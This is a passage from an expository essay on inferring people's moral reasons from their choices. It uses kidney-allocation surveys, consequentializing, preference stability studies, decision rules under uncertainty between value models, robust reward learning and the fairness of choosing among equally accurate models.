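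Verdicts can still rule out some reasons. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, about a guest who thinks it rude to take the biggest slice of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small slices are on offer, the guest must take the small one. No fixed ranking of slices fits both verdicts, because the first requires the medium and small slices to tie and the second requires the small one to rank higher. So the guest's reasons have to include how a slice compares with the others on offer.

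How many explanations verdicts can rule out depends on which properties we accept as possible reasons. Dietrich and List show that if we accept every property, even "being this option in this situation," we can explain any set of verdicts with a single property. They suggest excluding such artificial properties, perhaps by asking which properties are natural, simple or salient to people. Someone has to make that judgment before looking at the choices.

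Even with a fixed list of properties, some differences between moral theories never show in people's choices. Dietrich and List prove that if different things matter in different situations according to one theory, there is another theory with the same verdicts in which the same things always matter. For example, parents who favor their own children might believe that each parent has a different reason, the good of that particular child, or that all parents have the same reason, the good of their own child. They would treat their children the same way in either case.

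### Recasting moral theories as rankings of outcomes

Philosophers have a general method for producing such ties, called consequentializing. A consequentialist theory ranks possible outcomes and permits an action only if no alternative has a better outcome. Jamie Dreier proposed in 1993 that we can turn other moral theories into consequentialist ones by counting whatever they forbid as a bad consequence. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes lower when they include a broken promise.

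That alone doesn't always reproduce the original verdicts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, but two broken promises are worse than one. Baumann's chapter *Going Algorithmic* explains that giving Abe's promise extra value in everyone's ranking would create the same problem for Bert, who might then have to break his promises so that Abe could keep his. Consequentializers therefore usually give each person a separate ranking. In this example, the worst outcome in each man's ranking is the one in which he breaks his own word.

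Dreier and Douglas Portmore both argue that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, but they disagree about whether the two are really different theories. Dreier thinks they are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Portmore thinks they are different because they disagree about what makes an action right. He prefers the consequentialist one because he finds it plausible that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. Critics reply that this gets the explanation backward, since a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong.

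In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one ranking of outcomes and that everyone should always choose the best outcome available. He argues that the recipe then fails for three kinds of theory: those that give different people different aims, those in which every available option can be wrong, and those in which adding or removing one option changes how two others compare.

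Brown illustrates the last kind with a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the outcomes are worth 120, 100 and 80, the minimum is 96, so the outcome worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is wrong. If they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the minimum is 80, so the outcomes worth 100 and 80 are both permissible. As with the slices of cake, no single ranking fits the theory, because the outcomes worth 100 and 80 would have to tie in one situation but not in the other.

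Suikkanen defends the recipe in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* by describing at least five ways to accommodate theories in which every option can be wrong. Other defenders let the ranking vary with the person or the available options. Brown objects that many different rankings would then produce the same verdicts, so there would be no single thing that everyone should maximize. Dietrich and List show that the recipe always works if we describe each option so fully that it can occur in only one situation, but the resulting ranking only repeats the verdicts without explaining them.

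Brown's limits seem right if we accept his definition, but they show only that one kind of counterpart doesn't always exist. The problem remains for someone trying to identify reasons, because Hanna and Omar's tie doesn't depend on that kind of counterpart, and Brown's own objection is that too many rankings fit. Baumann, in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, considers the possibility that traditions such as Kantianism and consequentialism agree on every verdict but give incompatible explanations. In that case, more moral judgments would not help us choose between them, because the tie would remain even if we had every possible judgment.

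However, people who act alike for different reasons may act differently if their beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two theories on which we should maximize happiness, one because God wills it and the other because it produces the best outcome. Believers in the two theories would do the same things, but only the first group would change course if they became convinced that God wanted something else.

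Hanna and Omar might differ in the same way. Suppose the patient who would gain 20 years once promised to let the patient who would gain 12 go first. Hanna and Omar would both currently ignore the promise. But it would be fairly easy to persuade Omar that the promise weakens the claim of the patient who made it. Hanna would be harder to persuade, because the promise doesn't affect how many years the kidney adds. Arguments can therefore reveal a difference in reasons even where test cases can't, although they do so by changing the views under study.

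### Reasons as causes

Many people assume that reasons are real states of a person that cause their choices. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for this in 1963. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The man who tips his waiter five euros may want to reward the waiter and also fear looking mean, yet only the fear may have moved him. It is hard to explain the difference between the two reasons unless the fear caused him to leave the tip and the wish to reward the waiter didn't. This view explains why the experiment with the hidden tip should work, since removing the friends from the scene removes a cause.

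If reasons are causes, at most one of two equally accurate models that imply different reasons can be right, even if nobody ever finds out which. Both may be wrong, because someone who compares patients roughly, one feature at a time, may have nothing in their head that corresponds to a weight of 0.8. The causal view is therefore more convincing about whether a person considered a patient's youth at all than about exactly how much it counted.

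### Models as useful summaries

The economist Milton Friedman took a more modest view of models in a 1953 essay, arguing that a theory should be judged by its predictions. His example was an expert billiards player, whose shots we can predict very well by assuming that he calculates angles with complicated formulas, even though he doesn't. On this view, a person chooses *as if* adding up weighted features, and the weights don't have to describe anything in the person's mind.

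If two models agree in every case, there is then nothing to discover about which is true, and a researcher can use whichever is more convenient. Some philosophers consequentialize for convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Seth Lazar, who recasts a theory with strict prohibitions as a ranking of outcomes so that he can apply the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains why the prohibitions hold.

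An advantage of this view is that it goes no further than the choices can support. But Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate only on typical patients, and a summary's success gives us little reason to trust it when conditions change. The billiards formulas, for example, would poorly predict how the player shoots with a sore wrist. A summary is also of little use to a hospital that owes a patient an explanation. If both models are merely convenient, the hospital can't honestly tell the patient that either one contains the reason for its decision.

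### Reasons as the best interpretation of a person

Davidson's later work and that of David Lewis suggest a third view, on which people's reasons are whatever best makes sense of everything they do and say. A good interpretation makes a person's beliefs mostly true and their actions mostly sensible in light of their desires. Davidson called this the principle of charity and argued that we couldn't attribute beliefs or desires to anyone without it. (He still thought that reasons cause actions. Interpretation determines which reasons a person has.)

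The best argument for this view is that it explains why nobody takes the anti-greedy nurse seriously. The claim that he hates relieving pain fits everything he does, but it makes him unintelligible as a person. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the assumption that he is roughly rational as something we must add to the evidence, whereas Davidson and Lewis treat it as part of what we mean by saying that somebody wants something.

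An interpreter who found Models 1 and 2 tied would look beyond the kidney survey. Someone who wants to give the young their fair share of life probably also has views about who should pay for pensions or whether a death at 90 is a tragedy. If two interpretations were still tied after that, Davidson would accept both, and he too compared them to temperature scales. Lewis was less willing to accept both, because he thought that if two really different accounts met every requirement equally well, we must have missed a requirement.

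Charitable interpretation can make people look more consistent than they are. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation changed their minds about a feature while explaining their choices. An interpreter looking for the most sensible overall account may read such confusion as a consistent policy that the person never had.

When two choice models are equally accurate, it usually doesn't matter much which of these views is right. Researchers should ask about the older patient with more to gain whether they are looking for a cause, a reliable summary or the best interpretation. The difference between the views matters mainly when no more questions would help, as with Hanna and Omar.

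### The same question ten times

Finding a person's reasons also requires that those reasons stay the same long enough to measure. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how stable people's answers are, using the ten-session kidney surveys that supplied the choices for the two-stage model. Six of the 60 pairs in each session appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers changed the order of the features and which patient was on the left to make the pairs harder to recognize. They analyzed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

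On easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they gave a different answer 10% to 18% of the time according to the paper's summary, and 10% to 14% according to its main tables. These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because they compare each answer with the person's most common one. On a typical controversial pair in the second study, two answers picked at random from the same person would differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people in that study never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

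Much of this could be noise around a stable set of weights. People changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the standard logistic model predicts. They also took longer to give unusual answers. On one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answers. Part of the link with similar scores comes from the fitting method, since the researchers fitted the weights to data that included the repeated pairs. A later study fitted the weights only to the other pairs and found the same link.

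Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of a simulated decider who always followed one fixed rule agreed on about 88%. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models therefore comes from fitting each model to 60 answers.

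The researchers take the remaining gap of about eight points as evidence that people changed how they decided. That is possible, but the invented decider never made a mistake. A real person with fixed weights who sometimes made mistakes on close pairs would also fall short of 88%. Simulating such a person would have been a fairer test.

Models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person fitted to different sessions. This comparison understates how much people's own views carry over from one day to the next. The researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes them more precise than models fitted to a single session.

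### Noise, learning and real change

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed on up to eight features. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

The researchers again fitted a model to each session. They measured agreement between two sessions as

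(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Agreement was lower when more time had passed between the sessions, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This is a weak effect, but it matters because pure noise should make two sessions disagree equally whether they are one day apart or ten. (People who left long gaps between sessions may also have been less careful in general.)

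Keswani and colleagues then divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both the stability of their answers and the stability of their models.

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with few features and relied on even fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
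| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their importance |

We can't infer how common real change is from the group sizes, because a median split labels about half of the people unstable however they answer. But judging by the patterns, the third group looks most like noise, since their answers to hard pairs varied while their overall approach hardly changed.

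The first two groups may have been learning what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can start with a complicated way of deciding and simplify it with practice. In that case, the later answers are the better guide to their reasons. But people also simplify when they are tired or bored, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. Tiredness should partly wear off between sessions, so researchers could check whether people go back to using more features at the start of each session.

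Real change is most plausible in the last group. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in one session and used it to predict later answers. For this group, predictions grew steadily worse with time when the model came from the first, third or fourth session, and the trend for the second fell just short of significance. Constant noise would make the predictions equally bad throughout, but growing carelessness could make them worse over time, just as real change would. A model fitted to some of the answers from the last session should predict the others well if people had moved to a new set of reasons, but not if they had stopped paying attention.

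Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show why someone changed. They suggest asking people to explain the change, which brings back the problem of confabulated reasons. Still, a person who is asked can decide which of their answers they stand by, and a model can't decide that for them.

People's answers to easy pairs hardly ever changed, and even on controversial pairs most people chose the same patient most of the time, so these findings don't show that people make up all their moral preferences on the spot. But someone who has never thought about whether the young should come first may give youth no definite weight. Each of their answers would still have causes, perhaps including their mood or the previous question, but there would be no lasting set of reasons behind them all. A tie between Model 1 and Model 2 would then be an accurate result, and more questions could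 break it only by prompting the person to form a view.

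## Acting when several models remain

A hospital may have to allocate a kidney before anyone knows which model of a person's values is right. Suppose it has agreed to follow the values of a patients' representative. Her past choices fit both Model 1, which puts most weight on years gained, and Model 2, which puts most weight on youth. She has said that years gained matter more to her than youth, so the hospital gives Model 1 a probability of 0.6. It can give the kidney to an older patient with more years to gain (option A) or to a younger patient (option B).

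### One decision worked through

The table gives invented values for the two options. An option's regret is how far its value falls below that of the best available option, under whichever model is right.

| Option | Model 1 (probability 0.6) | Model 2 (probability 0.4) | Average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: older patient | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B: younger patient | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 | 3 |

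If the hospital uses the likelier model, it chooses A. Philosophers call the same rule My Favorite Theory when it is applied by people who don't know which moral theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists several objections, including that the rule ignores the stakes, which here are 3 points if Model 1 is right and 6 if Model 2 is. The rule also depends on how finely we divide the models. If researchers split Model 1 into two slightly different versions with a probability of 0.3 each, Model 2 becomes the likeliest and the hospital switches to B, although nobody has learned anything new about the representative.

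Averaging takes the stakes into account and favors B, by 6.6 to 6. But it needs probabilities, which a Rashomon set doesn't provide. Two other rules don't need them. The worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the option whose lowest value is highest, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Both favor B here, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that they give the same answer only in special cases. If Model 2 valued B at 1 instead of 6, the worst-case rule would still pick B, because A's lowest value is 0. Minimax regret would pick A, because A's largest regret would be 1 point and B's would be 3.

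A lottery can reduce the largest regret further. If the hospital gives the older patient a one-in-three chance, the expected regret is 2 whichever model is right, but the average value falls from 6.6 to 6.4.

A more cautious hospital could act on the models only where they agree. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) applies the same standard to choice data, treating a preference for one option over another as identified only if every preference relation that fits the data includes it. When youth and years gained have a correlation of 0.9, Models 1 and 2 agree on about 91% of pairs, so the hospital could settle most cases this way. It would still need another rule for the rest, including this case. The share of settled cases also shrinks as the hospital adds models, and models can agree because they share a mistake, as happens in ensembles of reward models.

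The hospital could also ask the representative another question. If it knew which model was right, it would choose A under Model 1 and B under Model 2, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Asking is therefore worth at most 8.4 − 6.6 = 1.8 points on average. A single answer would leave some doubt about which model is right, but it could still improve the choice. Suppose the hospital asks about a test case in which Model 1 gives the older patient a 0.77 chance of being chosen and Model 2 gives 0.23. If the hospital then chooses A when the representative picks the older patient and B when she doesn't, the answer is worth about 0.8 points on average.

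By contrast, asking a question to which the models give probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88 would not change the choice here. A has the higher average only if the probability of Model 1 is above two thirds, and neither answer would raise it that far. There is no time for a long survey once a kidney has been donated, so a hospital should look for cases like this one when it designs its policy.

### Putting the models on a common scale

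Averaging, maximin and minimax regret require comparing Model 1's numbers with Model 2's, and choice data don't show how to do that. A decision-maker can avoid the comparison by following the likelier model or by acting only when the models agree.

If we multiply all of Model 1's values by three, its ranking of the options stays the same, but A is now worth 30 and B 21, so averaging and minimax regret both switch to A. If we instead subtract 10 from Model 1's original values, those two rules still pick B, but the worst-case rule switches to A because the lowest value is now −3 for B and 0 for A. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils." The second theory would get far too much influence because its numbers are larger.

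A fitted logistic model gives its values a definite size, but it would assign larger values to a careful respondent than to a careless one who cared just as much. Models of groups have the same problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that identical pairwise comparisons can come from populations whose preferences differ greatly in strength. It describes distortion, a measure of the worst possible loss of welfare, but this measure considers only reward functions that are already normalized.

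One proposed solution is to find something both models value and treat it as worth the same in each. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, so it seems natural to count a unit of welfare equally under both. Models 1 and 2 share two considerations, and the answer depends on which consideration we treat as worth the same in both.

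Suppose the older patient scores 1 on years gained and 0 on youth, and the younger patient scores 0.4 and 0.9. With the usual weights (0.8 on years gained and 0.2 on youth in Model 1, the reverse in Model 2), Model 1 favors the older patient by 0.3 and Model 2 favors the younger by 0.6, the same ratio as in the table. To make years gained worth the same in both models, we multiply Model 2's scores by four, and averaging then favors the younger patient by a wide margin. To make youth worth the same, we instead multiply Model 1's scores by four, and averaging favors the older patient.

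Other proposals rescale the models' values so that some statistic is equal across models. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal under every theory. With only two options, the choice then always follows the more probable model, so the hospital again chooses A. Rules that rescale the values separately for each decision can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose three equally probable models rank three patients, from first to last, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In pairwise choices, Lockhart's rule would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

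Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, therefore prefer to fix the scale once for all decisions. They want equally probable theories to have equal influence, and argue that giving every theory the same overall range doesn't achieve this. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism that values outcomes between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. This means Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

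They tentatively recommend equalizing the variance instead. This handles Sophie's case better, but the variance depends on which options we include and how much each one counts. If youth and years gained vary equally among a hospital's patients, Models 1 and 2 already have the same variance, and averaging picks the younger patient. If youth varies twice as much as years gained and their correlation is 0.9, equalizing the variances makes Model 1's values about 50% larger relative to Model 2's. Averaging then picks the older patient, so the choice between these two people would depend on which other patients the hospital expected to see.

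Gustafsson, who had earlier defended My Favorite Theory, raises a further objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Following the favorite theory can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all plausible. The same is true of equalizing variances and several related rules.

Since no scale is clearly right, it makes sense to check how much the decision depends on the scale. In the table, averaging favors B unless Model 1's values are scaled up by more than a third, and minimax regret favors B unless they are more than doubled. A hospital might reasonably trust a decision that stays the same when the scale changes tenfold, but this decision changes under both methods.

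### Measuring the possible loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much someone could lose by using the wrong reward function. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the evidence and treat it as the true one. These methods don't estimate the possible loss.

Their framework starts from the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback. The feedback can include demonstrations, comparisons or anything else that rules out some reward functions, and each new piece can only keep the set the same or shrink it. The researcher also specifies what the reward function is for. If L(r, x) is the loss from decision x when r is the true reward function, they choose the x that minimizes

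max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

They call this minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for that purpose. When the purpose is to choose an action, the loss is regret. If the feasible set consists of the two models in the table, the method selects B and the uninformativeness is 3. Treating Model 1 as the truth could lead to a regret of 6.

Skalse and colleagues asked whether ambiguity about rewards could matter for a given use. Lazzati and Metelli's measure also shows how much it could matter.

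Rob-ReL is an algorithm for one particular task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest (M) and smallest (m) differences in value between the two policies across all feasible reward functions, and returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2. The error can't exceed (M − m)/2.

The demonstration of Rob-ReL uses a simulated person, Alice, who values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right along a road to always steering left, given six pieces of feedback. The true difference is 0.39, but the feedback allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward function could be wrong by up to 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. In a case like this, the most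 useful result is the size of the possible error, which shows that the researcher needs more feedback.

Rob-ReL has to estimate people's behavior and its consequences from samples. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its loss exceeds the uninformativeness by no more than a chosen margin, and its estimate of the uninformativeness is accurate to within the same margin. The number of samples and computing steps increases only polynomially as the problem grows or the margin shrinks. The proof requires that some reward function satisfy all the feedback with some slack.

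The guarantee also assumes that the true reward function is in the feasible set. If the representative wants kidneys to go equally to two districts and the researcher considers only models that score patients one at a time, the real loss could be larger than the stated maximum. A guarantee for current patients also may not hold for future ones. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of policies doesn't generally apply to another. The paper therefore tries to estimate people's weights accurately enough to reuse them when the available policies change.

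Lazzati and Metelli also find that when the task is to return a reward function, the safest one may lie outside the feasible set. A hospital that guards against the worst case could therefore use values that the evidence shows the representative doesn't hold. That may be a sensible compromise, but the hospital shouldn't describe those values as hers.

### More qualified patients than places

Using different models from the Rashomon set at different hospitals might reduce the unfairness of relying on one model. A patient whom one model rejects might then have a chance at another hospital. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether equally good models spread opportunities in this way.

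When there are more qualified people than places, many different selections are equally good. Jain and colleagues measure the quality of a selection by the share of selected people who are qualified. If n people, of whom q are qualified, compete for k places, and a selection includes j qualified people, the number of equally good selections is

(ways to choose j from q) × (ways to choose k − j from n − q).

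With ten people, six of them qualified, and five places, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to select four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are over 3.2 million ways to fill ten places from 25 qualified applicants.

The researchers used data modeled on the records of a large hospital that had to choose patients for a program for people with serious health needs. A patient qualified if they would have at least one, two or three chronic illnesses in the following year, depending on the simulation. In each of 250 simulations per setting, 1,000 patients competed for a limited number of places. The researchers produced sets of nearly equally accurate models in four ways, such as using different features or different samples of the training data. Under each model, the places went to the patients with the highest predicted chance of qualifying.

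The models mostly selected the same patients. Selections from two different models gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn at random from all the equally good selections. In the setting where 32% of patients qualified and 25% could enroll, any one selection left out about 32% of the qualified patients. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were left out of every selection, depending on how the researchers produced the models, so with some methods nearly all the qualified patients left out of one selection were left out of all of them.

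The selected Black patients also had more chronic illnesses than the selected White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Even in the models' least discriminatory selection, the ratio of Black to White patients' chronic illnesses was about 1.2. Jain and colleagues constructed an equally good selection with a ratio of about 0.9.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers knew who would turn out to be ill. A hospital doesn't know this in advance, so it can't pick from the full range of equally good selections. The results still show that agreement among accurate models is weak evidence that rejected patients have weaker claims, since the models may all lack the same information.

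Jain and colleagues' discussion of claims applies especially to scarce organs. On one view of fairness, people who need an organ equally have equal claims to it and should have equal chances of getting it. Always giving the organ to the person with the highest score leaves the others with no chance. This could also happen with models of moral values. If every model fitted to a survey gives drinking a large weight, heavy drinkers will lose under all of them, even if many respondents would have preferred to flip a coin. The analogy is limited because the study's models predict illness rather than values, and because the study treats all qualified patients as benefiting equally, whereas kidney patients can differ greatly in how much they would gain.

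A partial lottery might help. Jain and colleagues gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and filled the rest by a lottery among the patients next in line, with better odds for higher scores. In the main settings, the share of selected patients who were qualified fell by at most about two percentage points. The lottery usually spread places more widely than the sets of models did, but two selections still agreed about 90% of the time.

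In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose something similar for language models that serve people with different values. They train several reward functions and weight them so that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. A system can then show users several answers, let them choose a perspective, or pick one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues don't claim to recover people's actual values, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences would produce the same shares.

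### Who chooses between equally accurate models

Rudin and colleagues see a large Rashomon set mainly as freedom to pick a simpler or fairer model. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first model they get, because they notice flaws in it. Algorithms can now list every good model of certain simple kinds, and interactive tools let users browse them. One such tool displays 1,365 decision trees for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A user can also look for a tree that fits what experts already know. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that very simple models match complicated ones on most tables of noisy data.

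Black and colleagues welcome the freedom to choose among equally accurate models, but argue that developers owe the people affected a justification for how they use it. A developer who looks only at accuracy may choose between very different models without noticing. Black and colleagues call such a choice arbitrary, and distinguish it from a random one, which someone deliberately leaves to chance. They want developers to specify, justify and document the properties besides accuracy that a model should have.

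Scholars disagree about how much individuals can demand. Black and colleagues cite Kim's legal argument that nobody is entitled to one accurate model over another, so an applicant can't complain if a lender picks the less discriminatory one. They also cite Creel and Hellman, who think arbitrariness is a serious wrong only when the same system shuts someone out everywhere. There may be more reason for concern in medicine because, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models.

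Most of this debate is about models that predict facts, such as whether a borrower will default. A lender who picks the fairer of two such models adds a moral standard to a factual prediction. But a model of the representative's values is supposed to supply the moral standard. Suppose a developer believes favoring the young is discrimination and chooses Model 1 because it seems fairer. The hospital then gives the kidney to the older patient and announces that it has followed the representative's values, although the developer's view of age decided the case. Choosing the simpler model can have the same effect if that model leaves out an exception the representative cares about.

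Technical methods for reconciling the models don't avoid this problem. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reduces disagreement between models but loses some accuracy, and it uses held-out data to guide the corrections. If those data contain only typical patients, they provide almost no evidence about what the representative would want for the older patient with more to gain.

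A hospital may have its own good reasons to reject Model 2, such as a law against age discrimination. It should then say that the law limits how far it can follow the representative, instead of attributing the law's priorities to her. Where no such limit applies, the representative could use the interactive tools herself to compare what each model would do in difficult cases, and reject the models whose choices she doesn't recognize as her own. Her choice wouldn't prove why she gave her earlier answers, but it would give the hospital a better basis than a developer's preference for saying that it is following her values.
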